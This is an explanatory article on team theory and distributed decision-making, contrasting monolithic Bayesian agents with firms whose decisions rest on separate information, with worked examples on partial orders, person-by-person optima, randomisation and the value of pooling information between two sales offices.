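# Distributed and monolithic agents: modelling decision-makers whose knowledge is spread across many local decisions

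## The single-agent model and what changes when information is not pooled

A distributed agent is a set of decisions that serve one goal but rest on different information. A firm is the usual example, because its employees act for the same company but most of them know little of what the others have just seen. A monolithic agent makes all its decisions from one pooled body of information. Textbooks usually start with the monolithic kind. Economists began developing the mathematics of the distributed kind, called team theory, in the 1950s, and control engineers took it further. Researchers in agent foundations, the field that asks what it takes for a physical system to count as an agent, have since reached similar questions through computer science.

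### The state-update model

The standard model of an agent, the state-update model, is a loop. The agent receives an observation, uses it to update one central internal state, and picks an action by reading that state. The world, which the action may have changed, then supplies the next observation. *The Agent Function*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, reduces this loop to two functions. The function remember(s, p) takes the current belief state s and the new percept p and returns the next belief state, while do(s, p) takes the same pair and returns a command. The past can influence the command only through the belief state, which holds everything the agent has kept from its history.

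The textbook's example is a program that buys toilet paper for a household. Each day it observes the price and the stock. It orders four dozen rolls if the house has fewer than five dozen and the price is below 90 per cent of its 20-day average, one dozen if the stock has fallen below a dozen, and otherwise nothing. The program has to keep the last 20 prices to follow this rule. A cruder version stores only a running average, which it moves each day by a twentieth of the gap between the new price and the old average.

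In the Bayesian form of the model the belief state is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, and Bayes' rule does the updating. If p(s) is the probability of state s before the observation, and p(o | s) the probability of observing o in that state, then the new probability is

p(s | o) = p(o | s) p(s) / Σ p(o | s′) p(s′), with the sum running over all states s′.

Suppose the buying program assigns a probability of 0.2 to the supplier running a sale this week, and low prices appear on 90 per cent of sale days and 30 per cent of ordinary days. One low price raises the probability to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or about 0.43. A second low price the next day raises it to about 0.69. The program then places the order with the highest expected payoff under the new distribution and waits for the next day's price. It no longer needs the two old prices to judge whether there is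 a sale, because the 0.69 already includes all the information they provided about it.

This loop describes a system only under fairly strict conditions. There must be one state that every decision can read. Every observation and command must also fall in a single order, which the textbook ensures by assuming a set of time points that map onto the real line. Finally, the agent must have perfect recall. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2021) states this condition exactly: the information behind each decision contains all the information behind the decision before it, together with every action taken so far. Working controllers often lack perfect recall. The running average has already lost the individual prices, and a driver who cannot tell whether he has passed an exit has a more serious failure of recall.

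### A person and a company

*Distributed Decisions* (2022), an essay by the agent foundations researcher John Wentworth, compares a person and a company with this model. A person looks roughly monolithic. About every 100 milliseconds, the brain receives observations from the eyes and ears, updates its model of the world, and moves muscles. In a company, by contrast, a cashier serves the customers in one shop while a marketing editor somewhere else rewords an advertisement. Each acts mostly on local information, most of which never reaches anybody else, and the company has no central state for observations to update.

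Wentworth admits that the loop is "not even all that accurate a model for a human", but he sets this aside for the sake of the contrast between a person and a company. If the brain only approximates a single state, the person and the company differ in degree, and "monolithic" describes a modelling choice more than a natural kind. Wentworth offers the comparison as an intuition and does not measure how much information moves within a brain or a firm.

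Wentworth drops the central state from the standard theory but keeps the goal and the probabilities. He defines a distributed Bayesian agent as one whose every action maximises expected utility given the information available for that action. By this definition, the cashier's ignorance of the advertisement is not a sign of irrationality.

### Why one timeline is not enough

Some two weeks before, Wentworth had gone after another of the assumptions, the single order of events. Writing as johnswentworth (2022), in *Against Time in Agent Models*, he built his argument on a familiar programming bug. A database field holds the word "foo". A cache, which is a second copy for quick access, should always match it. Process 1 overwrites the field with "bar" and then writes "bar" to the cache. Process 2 reads the field and then writes whatever it has read to the cache. The two run in parallel, so their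 steps can fall in this order:

1. Process 2 reads "foo".
2. Process 1 overwrites the field with "bar".
3. Process 1 writes "bar" to the cache.
4. Process 2 writes "foo" to the cache.

The database now holds "bar" and the cache holds "foo". There are six ways to interleave the four steps that keep each process's steps in order, and only this one leaves the cache wrong at the end. A programmer can therefore run the code many times without noticing the error.

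Each process fits the state-update model on its own, but Wentworth proves that the two together do not. There is no guaranteed order between process 1 overwriting the field and process 2 reading it, so a single timeline could at best put these two steps at the same moment. The same is true of process 1 writing to the cache and process 2 reading the field. Both of process 1's steps would then happen at the same moment as process 2's read, and so at the same moment as each other, but one of them definitely comes after the other.

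The argument long predates the essay. In *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (1978) defined a relation called "happened before". Within one process, an earlier event happened before a later one. The sending of a message happened before its receipt. If A happened before B and B happened before C, then A happened before C. Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. Lamport noted that treating concurrent events as simultaneous leads to the contradiction that Wentworth describes. He also gave an algorithm that uses counters and an arbitrary rule for ties to put all the events into one sequence. Engineers can use such a sequence, for instance, to decide which process may have a shared resource next. However, many different sequences fit the same events, and the system itself determines only the partial order.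 The proof therefore shows that no single sequence captures what the system guarantees, although the steps of a particular run can still be listed in order.

A partial order specifies which event came first for some pairs of events but not for others. It is usually drawn as a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, a set of nodes joined by arrows in which no path leads back to its own start. The cache's graph has two arrows, one inside each process, and none between the processes. Wentworth proposes drawing an agent and its environment together as one DAG, in which every node is a small local computation, and marking off part of it as the agent. The boundary would be a Markov blanket, a cut through which all influence between the two parts has to pass, though he adds that this is only a starting point and not quite right. A company is no harder to draw this way than a person. The cashier's sale and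 the editor's rewording are two nodes with no path between them.

Wentworth equates this graph with a causal model, which some readers questioned. In the comments on *Against Time in Agent Models*, Leon Lang objected that in an ordinary causal model each node's value depends only on its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and some independent noise. Such a model can't represent the fact that whether process 2 reads "foo" or "bar" depends on which process got there first. Lang later added that he had probably misread the essay, and that Wentworth did intend a model without this problem but had not said how to build it. Another commenter, Ramana Kumar, thought that real systems might pose a worse problem. Suppose X and Y both start at 0. One program writes 1 to X and then reads Y, while a second writes 1 to Y and then reads X. Under what programmers call relaxed memory, both programs can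 read 0. No interleaving of the four steps produces that result, because each program writes before it reads, and each read would also have to come before the other program's write, which makes the order circular. Kumar's explanation was that reads and writes are not indivisible events, so whether a causal model fits depends on what one takes as a node.

Lang's objection can be partly answered by adding a node for the timing itself. What process 2 reads is then an ordinary function of the timing and of what process 1 wrote. This is enough for the cache, but it gets awkward when the timing decides which of two parties can observe the other, because a fixed graph then needs arrows in both directions. In 1971 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen had proposed a model that avoids this problem. It has no clock or arrows, and specifies only what each decision may depend on. Heymann and colleagues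 explain that the order of moves in this model is derived from the information, if there is an order at all. For example, if Alice's information includes Bob's action and his does not include hers, then Bob moved first. The order may even differ from one outcome to another. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form* (2020) gives Witsenhausen's condition for a consistent model, which is that some such ordering exists in which nobody's information depends on a later decision. *Causal Inference Theory with Information Dependency Models* (2021), also by Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, shows that every structural causal model translates into this form, and that the form also covers systems that no DAG can represent.

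### The static team

The simplest mathematical model of a distributed agent, the static team, ignores timing. The economist Jacob Marschak started team theory in 1955 with "Elements for a Theory of Teams". *Team Decision Problems*, a discussion paper by Roy Radner and Marschak (1955), became Radner's 1962 journal article, and the two men's book *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972) became the main reference. They define a team as a group of decision-makers with the same goal and the same prior probabilities but different information. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (2016) calls a team static if only Nature affects what each member observes. If one member's action changes what another observes, the problem is dynamic and much harder.

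The formal version in a survey by the control engineer Pravin Varaiya (1972), *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems*, has these parts, with a slight change of letters:

- a state of the world s, with a probability p(s) on which all members agree;
- an observation yᵢ = ηᵢ(s) for each member i;
- an action aᵢ = δᵢ(yᵢ) for each member i;
- a payoff u(s, a₁, …, aₙ) that all members share.

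The functions η₁, …, ηₙ make up the information structure, which specifies what each decision has as its input. Each δᵢ is a decision rule: it gives an action for every observation that member i might receive. The full list of rules, one for each decision, is the joint policy, and the team's problem is to find the joint policy that maximises

Σ p(s) u(s, a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ = δᵢ(ηᵢ(s)) and the sum runs over all states s.

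Varaiya remarks in a footnote that the theory depends on the common prior p, and that the framework cannot address many important questions that arise because people have different expectations.

For example, two floors of an office each have a cupboard for printer paper, and each cupboard is empty with probability 1/2, independently of the other. A clerk on each floor sees only the cupboard there and decides whether to order paper. One delivery is enough for both floors. The payoff is 1 if the clerks send exactly one order when at least one cupboard is empty, or no order when both are full, and 0 otherwise. If each clerk orders only on finding an empty cupboard, they succeed in three of the four equally likely states and send two orders in the fourth, so their expected payoff is 0.75. No joint policy does better, because none can succeed in all four states. Success when both cupboards are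 full requires that neither clerk order on seeing a full one. Success in the two mixed states then requires each clerk to order on seeing an empty one, so they send two orders when both are empty.

If both clerks could see both cupboards, they would always succeed, for instance by having the ground-floor clerk place every order. Their expected payoff would be 1. This is the pooled benchmark, the best expected payoff the clerks could get from the same decisions if each had everyone's information. It is never lower than the team's best result without pooling, because a clerk who sees everything can ignore part of it. The gap between the two depends on the payoff as well as the information. If each floor needed its own delivery, each clerk could act on one cupboard alone, and the team would lose nothing by not pooling information.

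The monolithic agent is the special case in which every ηᵢ is the same function η. All members then receive the same observation y, and the team's sum splits into a separate problem for each value of y, which is to choose the whole list a₁, …, aₙ to maximise Σ p(s | y) u(s, a₁, …, aₙ). This is the problem of a single decision-maker who updates by Bayes' rule and takes one action with n parts, which is one turn of the state-update loop. With different ηᵢ the sum does not split. For example, the upstairs clerk's response to an empty cupboard has to work both when the downstairs cupboard is empty and when it is full.

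Theorists can still model a team as a single agent. In the method behind *Common Information Approach for Static Team Problems with Polish Spaces* (2023), an imaginary coordinator knows only what all the members know in common, and gives each member a rule for using their private information. The coordinator is a single agent, but it chooses among rules instead of actions, and there are far more rules than actions. Each clerk in the office has two possible actions and two possible observations, which makes four possible rules. With ten possible observations, there would be 1,024.

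This growth makes team problems hard to solve. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* recounts Tsitsiklis and Athans's proof that the general team problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Varaiya had earlier concluded from the special cases then available that a designer would choose a team only where physical or institutional constraints rule out a central decision-maker. He also saw that some of his colleagues assumed the opposite, that decentralised decisions save computation. Both can be right, because good rules are hard to find but the clerks who follow them have very little to compute. Varaiya thought that settling the matter would require models in which the members exchange messages and revise their decisions as they go.

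If the members have different goals, the team problem becomes a game, or an incentive problem like those the economist Theodore Groves studied, in which employees far down a hierarchy pursue their own aims and their leaders cannot monitor them. Most of the cases that follow hold the goal fixed to isolate the effect of information.

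## Two friends looking for the same film

In the main example in *Distributed Decisions*, Wentworth and some friends want to watch *10 Things I Hate About You* in the evening. He looks for it on Netflix while a friend searches their parents' pile of DVDs. The friend doesn't find it there and tries Netflix too, not knowing that Wentworth already has.

A single person who looks on Netflix, asks a friend for a copy and then looks on Netflix again has forgotten the result of the first search, and no series of Bayesian updates would lead to the repeat. Wentworth does not think the repetition is obviously a mistake when two people are searching. Messages take time, so it may be quicker for both to search than for either to wait to hear from the other.

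### When checking twice is the best plan

Wentworth gives no numbers, so this simplified version of the example uses illustrative ones. Ana and Ben are each free in the afternoon with probability 0.5, independently, and neither knows whether the other is free. A friend who is free has time to check one service. The film is on Netflix with probability 0.6 and on Amazon with probability 0.25, also independently. The payoff is 1 if somebody finds the film and 0 otherwise, so the expected payoff is the probability of finding it.

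| Who is free | Probability | Both rules say Netflix | Ana Netflix, Ben Amazon | Both know who is free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Ana | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Only Ben | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected payoff | | 0.45 | 0.3875 | 0.475 |

The 0.7 is the chance that at least one of the two services has the film, 1 − 0.4 × 0.75. Compared with both checking Netflix, agreeing on separate services raises the chance of finding the film by 0.1 when both friends are free, but lowers it by 0.35 when only Ben is free and he uses his one check on Amazon. These two cases are equally likely, so it is better for both to check Netflix. Sending both to Amazon gives only 0.1875, so both checking Netflix is the team optimum, meaning that no other joint policy does better.

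The last column is the pooled benchmark, which is only 0.025 higher. Ana could close the gap with a single message telling Ben whether she is free, so that he can take Amazon when she is and Netflix when she is not. If waiting for her message would lower their chances by more than 2.5 percentage points, he should not wait.

A reader of Wentworth's essay objected that the friends repeat the search because neither asks what the other is going to do. In this model Ben can ask, but his best choice depends on how busy Ana is. Suppose Ben is free, and Ana checks Netflix whenever she is free, which happens with probability q. If Ben checks Netflix, they find the film with probability 0.6, whether or not she also looks. If he checks Amazon, the probability is 0.25 + 0.75 × q × 0.6. With q = 0.5 that is 0.475 (equal to the pooled benchmark only by coincidence), so he should check Netflix. Amazon is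 the better choice only when q is above 7/9, or about 0.78, so the reader's objection holds only for friends who are nearly always free.

One person with time for two checks never faces this trade-off. Checking Netflix and then Amazon finds the film with probability 0.7, while checking Netflix twice finds it with probability 0.6.

### What each decision should maximise

Ben's calculation is an instance of a general result that Wentworth proved in *[Request for Distillation] Coherence of Distributed Decisions With Different Inputs Implies Conditioning*, a terse post he hoped someone else would rewrite more readably. The proof below uses the static team's notation, where member i observes ηᵢ(s) and follows the rule δᵢ.

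1. The expected payoff of a joint policy is E[u] = Σ p(s) u(s, δ₁(η₁(s)), …, δₙ(ηₙ(s))), where the sum runs over all states.
2. Pick one member i and one input o, and let a be the action that member i takes on receiving o. Hold everything else fixed, including member i's responses to all other inputs. Write U(s, a) for the payoff in state s when member i takes action a and the others follow their rules. The sum then splits into two parts: E[u] = Σ p(s) U(s, a) + C. The sum now runs only over the states in which ηᵢ(s) = o, and C covers all the other states.
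3. The choice of a makes no difference to C, because in those states member i receives some other input and gives some other response.
4. In the states that remain, p(s) = P(o) p(s | o), where P(o) is the probability that member i receives o. The first part is therefore P(o) Σ p(s | o) U(s, a), which is P(o) E[u | ηᵢ(s) = o].
5. P(o) is positive and does not depend on a, so it drops out. The best action on input o is the one that maximises E[u | ηᵢ(s) = o].

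Wentworth writes this last expression as E[u | fᵢ(X) = o], where X is the state and fᵢ is the observation. Some of the sums in his post leave out the probabilities, and he confirmed to a reader that this was a typo.

Ben is free with probability 0.5. If both rules say Netflix, the friends find the film with probability 0.6 when he is free and 0.3 when he is busy, so the total is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. If he switches to Amazon, the total becomes 0.5 × 0.475 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3875. The second term is the same in both sums because Ben's choice of what to do when free has no effect when he is busy.

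Ben and Ana can still use conditional probability without a central state. Ben conditions the prior he shares with Ana on what he knows, acts, and passes nothing on. Ana conditions the same prior on different information. Besides judging where the film is, Ben has to know what Ana would do with each input she might have and how likely those inputs are, because U(s, a) depends on her rule.

One of the two assumptions Wentworth states for the proof is that no member's action affects what another member observes. Letting ηᵢ depend on earlier actions as well as on the state relaxes this assumption. Member i then maximises the expected payoff given an input that those actions helped to produce. The structure of the proof stays the same, but members who act earlier must now account for what their actions will reveal to those who act later.

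Wentworth also assumes that the response to o does not affect states in which member i does not receive o. Suppose Ben knows Ana so well that he can predict where she would look if she were free, and he bases his own choice on that prediction. Her choice of where to look on free days then also affects what happens on her busy days, so step 3 fails. He calls such cases "Newcomblike", after Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor decides what to put in a box by forecasting the player's choice. He suggests handling them with functional decision theory, which treats a choice as the output of a function that may appear in several places. A driver who must use the same rule at two identical exits raises a related difficulty.

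### A best reply that is not the best plan

Every team optimum satisfies the condition in step 5 for every member and every input, since otherwise changing one response would raise the expected payoff. But rules can satisfy the condition without being a team optimum. Suppose two people each choose A or B without seeing the other's choice. The payoff is 10 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B, and 0 if they differ. When both choose B, each is making the best choice given the other's rule, because switching alone would lower the payoff from 6 to 0. This is not a team optimum, because the payoff would be 10 if both chose A.

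Choosing B together is a person-by-person optimum, a joint policy that no change to a single member's rule can improve. In *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions*, Serdar Yüksel and Naci Saldi treat the term as a synonym for Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept for games between players with different goals. The matching problem also has a worse person-by-person optimum, in which each person chooses A with probability 0.375. A and B are then equally good replies, and the expected payoff is 3.75.

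Both people in this example know all the facts about the world, so better information about it would not help them. The trouble comes from changing one rule at a time. Game theorists call the problem Hi-Lo. Most people find A the obvious choice, but the best-reply condition alone can't explain why. Some theorists explain it by "team reasoning", in which each player asks what the pair should do and then does their part. A designer who writes both rules has an easier task, because she can compare joint policies and choose the one that scores 10 over the one that scores 6.

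In Hi-Lo, two people can reach 10 without communicating during the game if they settled on A beforehand or somebody else gave them both their rules. This is a counterexample to the reason *Centralized Versus Decentralized Team Games of Distributed Stochastic Differential Decision Systems* (2013) gives for looking only for person-by-person optima, which is that members cannot do better because they do not communicate their actions to each other.

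The distinction also matters for computation. When there are too many joint policies to compare, a natural method is to improve one member's rule at a time and stop when no single change helps. If it starts at two Bs, this method stops immediately. Radner's theorem rules out such suboptimal stopping points for an important class of static teams, roughly those in which the payoff is a smooth, concave function of the actions. Yüksel and Saldi note that with the right kind of convexity, step-by-step methods may converge to the team optimum. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) warns that researchers who take the limit of infinitely many members typically find an equilibrium without establishing that it is the only one, and such an equilibrium need not be the team's best policy.

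### From efficiency to probabilities

The derivation takes the probabilities p(s) as given, as team theory does. Wentworth wants to derive them from a weaker assumption, Pareto efficiency. A system is Pareto-efficient across several goals if it cannot do better on one without doing worse on another. He infers that the choices of such a system must maximise some weighted sum of the goals, with a positive weight for each. If one of the goals is an amount of money and its weight is 1, the other weights work as prices. If the goals are all the same goal in different possible worlds, the weights work as probabilities once they are scaled to add up to 1.

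This inference needs a condition that the post does not mention. The set of payoff lists that the system can achieve has to be convex, which means that any weighted average of two achievable lists is also achievable. (Even then, some of the weights may have to be zero.) A single decision-maker can meet the condition by tossing a coin. Suppose she has three options. Left gives her 1 in world 1 and 0 in world 2, written (1, 0), Right gives (0, 1), and Safe gives (0.4, 0.4). Without a coin, Safe is Pareto-efficient but maximises no weighted sum, because for any weights that sum to 1, either Left or Right has a weighted payoff of at least 0.5, while Safe has 0.4. If she can toss a fair coin between Left and Right, she gets (0.5, 0.5) on average, which is better than Safe in both worlds, so Safe is no longer efficient.

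Separate coins are not enough for a team. Two members each choose A or B without knowing which of the two worlds holds and without seeing each other's choice. The payoffs are (1, 0) if both choose A, (0, 1) if both choose B, and (0, 0) if their choices differ. If each member tosses their own fair coin, they both choose A a quarter of the time and both choose B a quarter of the time, so their expected payoffs are (0.25, 0.25).

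The payoffs (0.25, 0.25) are Pareto-efficient among policies in which the two members randomise separately, meaning that no such policy does better in one world without doing worse in the other. Let α and β be the members' probabilities of choosing A. The expected payoff is αβ in world 1 and (1 − α)(1 − β) in world 2. Since α + β is at least 2√(αβ), the payoff in world 2 is at most (1 − √(αβ))². If the payoff in world 1 is above 0.25, then √(αβ) is above 0.5 and the payoff in world 2 is below 0.25. By symmetry, the same holds with the worlds exchanged.

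The team's strategy still doesn't maximise any weighted sum of its payoffs in the two worlds. With weights w and 1 − w, its weighted payoff is always 0.25, while two As give w and two Bs give 1 − w, and one of these is at least 0.5. The team is therefore efficient given what its members can do separately, but it does not act as if it assigned probabilities to the worlds. If the members can both see one fair coin, they can choose two As on heads and two Bs on tails. This gives (0.5, 0.5), which is better in both worlds and maximises the equally weighted sum.

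Yüksel and Saldi prove the general version. They consider the set of probability distributions over states, observations and actions that a static team can produce. This set is not convex when the members have only private randomness, but it becomes convex if the team may choose any shared random device. A particular shared device may not be enough. For example, with a single fair coin toss, the two members cannot reach (2/3, 1/3), which would need a coin that lands heads two times in three.

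They also prove that, under perfect recall, the set is convex even without a shared device. In the example, the member who goes first could toss a private coin and the other could copy the result, which again gives (0.5, 0.5). A team must therefore arrange a kind of coordination that a monolithic agent has automatically.

Members who can talk beforehand can often arrange it easily, for example by agreeing to go by the last digit of a published number that neither can predict. The gap in the argument matters more to someone who observes a system that nobody planned, finds no waste in it, and wants to conclude that it has implicit probabilities. In *Distributed Decisions*, Wentworth avoids the Pareto step by relying on an earlier argument that any system which steers the world into a small set of states can be described as maximising expected utility. The probabilities in that description belong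 to the model that somebody uses to describe the system.

Once the team has probabilities for the worlds, a coin cannot raise its best expected payoff. Yüksel and Saldi show this for static teams in general, with both private and shared coins. Randomising gives an average of the expected payoffs of joint policies without coins, which cannot be higher than the best of them. If the two worlds in the example are equally likely, two As, two Bs and the shared coin all have an expected payoff of 0.5. The shared coin helps only a team that wants a guarantee. In the worse of the two worlds, the expected payoff is 0 if both friends always choose A, 0.25 if they use separate coins and 0.5 if they share one. This guarantee is valuable if the world can be picked by an opponent who knows the plan but not how the coin will land. *Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team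 Games* (2021) examines private and common randomness both in ordinary teams and in teams that face an opponent.

### Why more than one decision

Thomas Kwa took up Wentworth's request and wrote a longer explanation of the proof. While working on it, he questioned in the comments on the original post why the argument needs several decisions. A poker player who plans her response to a raise, a call or a fold is making one decision with three possible inputs. For each input, she considers only the worlds in which she would receive it. All five steps of the derivation work for this single decision.

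Wentworth's first explanation did not satisfy Kwa, so Wentworth offered another. He said that behaviour in a single decision cannot show whether the agent cares about the world or about its own input, because one can always define a utility function over the action and the input that the agent maximises just as well. One could do the same for many decisions, using the full list of inputs. But with enough decisions, that list takes more bits to write down than the world does, so a model in which all the inputs come from one underlying world is more compact. Wentworth also thought that with many decisions some patterns of behaviour should fit no utility function over worlds, though he had no example to prove it.

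Kwa gives the example of a diner who chooses restaurants by their online ratings. If she always picks the lowest-rated one, perhaps she likes bad food. If she picks the highest-rated restaurant when she reads Grubhub and the lowest-rated when she reads Yelp, her choices are harder to explain, though she may value good delivery food and terrible service. Kwa argues that with enough such choices, there may be no property of the restaurants that she could be maximising.

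He also estimated how many choices would be enough. If the world has b bits of state and each observation reveals c bits, his counting argument is certain to apply after about b/c observations. He puts the state of the universe at about 10¹²⁵ bits, so an agent would have to act coherently across roughly 10¹²⁵ decisions. He adds that the number might be lower if the agent can observe only 10¹⁰ bits of the world. At 100 bits per observation, that would still mean a hundred million decisions.

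Counting alone cannot establish the conclusion, however large the number, because any joint policy maximises some payoff. If the payoff is defined as the number of decisions that follow the policy, the policy maximises it in every world. This payoff depends only on the world and the actions, since each input is a function of the state of the world. The conclusion therefore requires some restriction on the payoff. Kwa's restaurant example includes one, because the diner is supposed to care about the restaurants and not about which website she read. Wentworth's point about compactness supplies another, since a payoff defined this way takes as long to write down as the policy itself.

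If we restrict what the payoff can be, two decisions can be enough to show that no single set of probabilities justifies both. Suppose that a bookmaker has two branches that trade in a ticket worth £1 if it rains tomorrow. The north branch always buys a ticket for 60 pence, which makes sense if rain is more than 60 per cent likely. The south branch always sells one for 40 pence, which makes sense if rain is less than 40 per cent likely. Together they lose 20 pence whatever the weather, so no probabilities can justify both habits if the payoff is money. Gilboa and Samuelson (2022), in *What were you thinking?*, treat decision theory as a test of whether a set of evaluations can be justified together, as when a fund manager has to say what beliefs lie behind her valuations.

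For a distributed agent, the test has to apply to rules, not to the actions of a single day. Suppose that the probability of rain is 0.5 and each branch sees its own forecast. Each forecast is right 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The north branch now buys at 60 pence only when its forecast is for rain, and the south branch sells at 40 pence only when its forecast is for dry weather. Each trade earns 10 pence on average and each branch trades on half the days, so the bookmaker makes an average of 10 pence a day. No other pair of rules would earn more from these forecasts. Yet on 21 per cent of days the north branch expects rain and the south branch expects dry weather, so both trade and the bookmaker is certain to lose 20 pence. If the branches could see both forecasts, they would make neither trade on those days, and the average profit would rise to about 14 pence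 a day.

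## Two sales offices that share a factory

How much a firm like the bookmaker gains by pooling information depends on how strongly its decisions affect one another. A firm with two sales offices and one factory is simple enough that the gain has an exact formula.

Office i sees its local demand μᵢ and sets its sales aᵢ. Both are differences from the normal plan: μ₁ = 1 means that demand at office 1 is one unit above normal, and a₁ = −1 means that office 1 sells one unit less than planned. Each demand has mean 0 and variance 1. The offices share the payoff

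2(μ₁a₁ + μ₂a₂) − a₁² − a₂² − 2qa₁a₂.

The first part rewards each office for selling more when its demand is high and less when it is low, and the squares penalise large departures from the plan. The last term comes from the factory. If both offices sell above plan, each one's sales raise the other's costs, and a larger q (between 0 and 1 for now) strengthens this effect. If one sells above plan and the other below, the factory's load evens out and the term becomes a saving. When both offices keep to the plan, the payoff is 0.

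Team theorists call this a quadratic team. In *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, Groves and Radner (1972) use a larger version for enterprises that draw on a common resource. They ask the reader to imagine a systems engineer who programs a computer to replace each manager, which keeps private interests out of the problem. They also use Radner's theorem that the average of each optimal decision is the same under every information structure. The information structure therefore affects only how the offices respond to news, so measuring everything from the plan loses nothing.

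### What pooling is worth

Suppose that a headquarters sees both demands and sets both sales figures. It should raise a₁ until a little more would add nothing to the payoff, which happens when a₁ + qa₂ = μ₁. The matching condition for office 2 is a₂ + qa₁ = μ₂. Together they give

a₁ = (μ₁ − qμ₂)/(1 − q²) and a₂ = (μ₂ − qμ₁)/(1 − q²).

With these choices the payoff simplifies to μ₁a₁ + μ₂a₂. If the two demands are independent, μ₁μ₂ averages to zero, so the pooled benchmark is 2/(1 − q²).

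Without a headquarters, each office has to choose the best action given its own demand and the other's rule. For office 1 this is a₁ = μ₁ − qE[a₂ | μ₁]. Office 1 can't infer anything about office 2 from its own demand, and office 2's sales are on average at plan, so the last term is zero. The best separate rules are therefore a₁ = μ₁ and a₂ = μ₂, and their expected payoff is 2 for every q.

The gain from pooling is the difference, 2q²/(1 − q²), which is 0.67 at q = 0.5, 0.02 at q = 0.1 and 0 at q = 0. If the offices barely affect each other, the firm can let them work separately, even if each knows very little about the other.

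The gain is easiest to understand when each demand is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The table uses q = 0.5, and its middle column is for a tempting but mistaken rule.

| Demands | Separate rules | Estimate, then act as headquarters would | Headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction (half of days) | 1 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Opposite directions (half of days) | 3 | 3.56 | 4 |
| Average payoff | 2 | 1.78 | 2.67 |

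When both offices face high demand, headquarters has each sell only 2/3 of a unit above plan, to avoid straining the factory. When one faces high demand and the other low, it has the first sell 2 units above plan and the second 2 units below. An office that sees only its own high demand cannot tell which case it is in, so it sells 1 unit above plan in both.

### Why the offices should not imitate headquarters

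The mistaken rule keeps headquarters' formula and replaces the missing demand with an estimate. Office 1's best estimate of μ₂ is zero, so it sells μ₁/(1 − q²), or 4/3 of a unit above plan when its demand is +1. Office 2 does the same. The expected payoff is 1.78, below the 2 they would get from the simpler separate rules.

The estimate is correct, but headquarters lets office 1 sell as much as 4/3 for each unit of μ₁ only because it also cuts office 2's sales by 2/3, which frees capacity at the factory. Office 2 does not see μ₁, so it cannot make that cut. Each office therefore expands as if the other were reducing its sales.

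In general, the mistake lowers the expected payoff by 2q⁴/(1 − q²)². When q is above about 0.71, the expected payoff is negative, and the offices would do better to ignore demand and keep to the plan. At q = 0.8, offices making the mistake would lose 4.32 on average, while offices using the separate rules would still earn 2.

Gattami (2011) recalls in *Deterministic Team Problems with Signaling* that people believed for a while that this method was optimal for teams. The belief is understandable because the method works for a single decision-maker with a quadratic payoff. A headquarters with imperfect figures for both demands can estimate the demands, put the estimates into its formula and do as well as its figures allow. It bases both decisions on the same estimates, so it adjusts each decision by the amount it assumed when setting the other.

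Suppose instead that office 2 reports its demand to office 1 and hears nothing back. The best rules are then a₂ = μ₂/(1 − q²) and a₁ = μ₁ − qμ₂/(1 − q²). At q = 0.5, office 2 should now use the multiplier 4/3, which was a mistake before. Office 2 has learned nothing new, but its best rule changes because office 1 can now respond to its demand. The expected payoff is 2.33, so the one-way message brings exactly half of the gain from pooling.

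### When one office's demand is a clue to the other's

Demand in two regions usually has common causes, such as the weather or the economy. Let ρ be the correlation between μ₁ and μ₂. If each demand is either +1 or −1, or if demands are normally distributed, office 1's best estimate of μ₂ is ρμ₁.

If office 2 sells kμ₂, office 1 expects it to sell kρμ₁ and should therefore sell (1 − qkρ)μ₁. The offices are alike, so both can use the same k, which has to satisfy k = 1 − qkρ. This gives k = 1/(1 + qρ) and an expected payoff of 2/(1 + qρ). With pooling it is 2(1 − qρ)/(1 − q²). At q = 0.5 the results are:

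| Correlation ρ | Separate rules | Estimate, then act as headquarters would | Pooled benchmark | Worth of pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.67 | 2.50 | 3.33 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.78 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 1.38 | 1.37 | 1.47 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0 |

All the payoffs fall as ρ rises, because the offices more often want to expand on the same days, which strains the factory. Pooling is worth 2q²(1 − ρ²)/((1 − q²)(1 + qρ)). The factor 1 − ρ² is the share of the variance in one office's demand that the other office cannot predict from its own demand.

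When ρ = 1, each office can work out the other's demand from its own. Both then have all the information headquarters would have, and they can meet its two conditions exactly without communicating. The firm is then a monolithic agent in the sense of the first section, although it has two offices and no centre. Imitating headquarters is also no longer a mistake, because each office makes the cut that the other expects.

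The offices still have to use what they can infer. If they kept to a₁ = μ₁ and a₂ = μ₂ at ρ = 1, they would get only 1, because each office would know that the other was expanding too but fail to allow for it.

### Choosing what each office will know

The information structure has been fixed so far, but Varaiya thought it more useful to let it vary, and called the standard results on optimal rules "of mild interest only". He defines the value of an information structure as the highest expected payoff that any joint policy can achieve with it. For independent demands at q = 0.5, that value is 2 for separate offices, 2.33 with a one-way link and 2.67 with a two-way link. Each direction adds a third of a unit a day, so the firm should pay for it only if it costs less than that.

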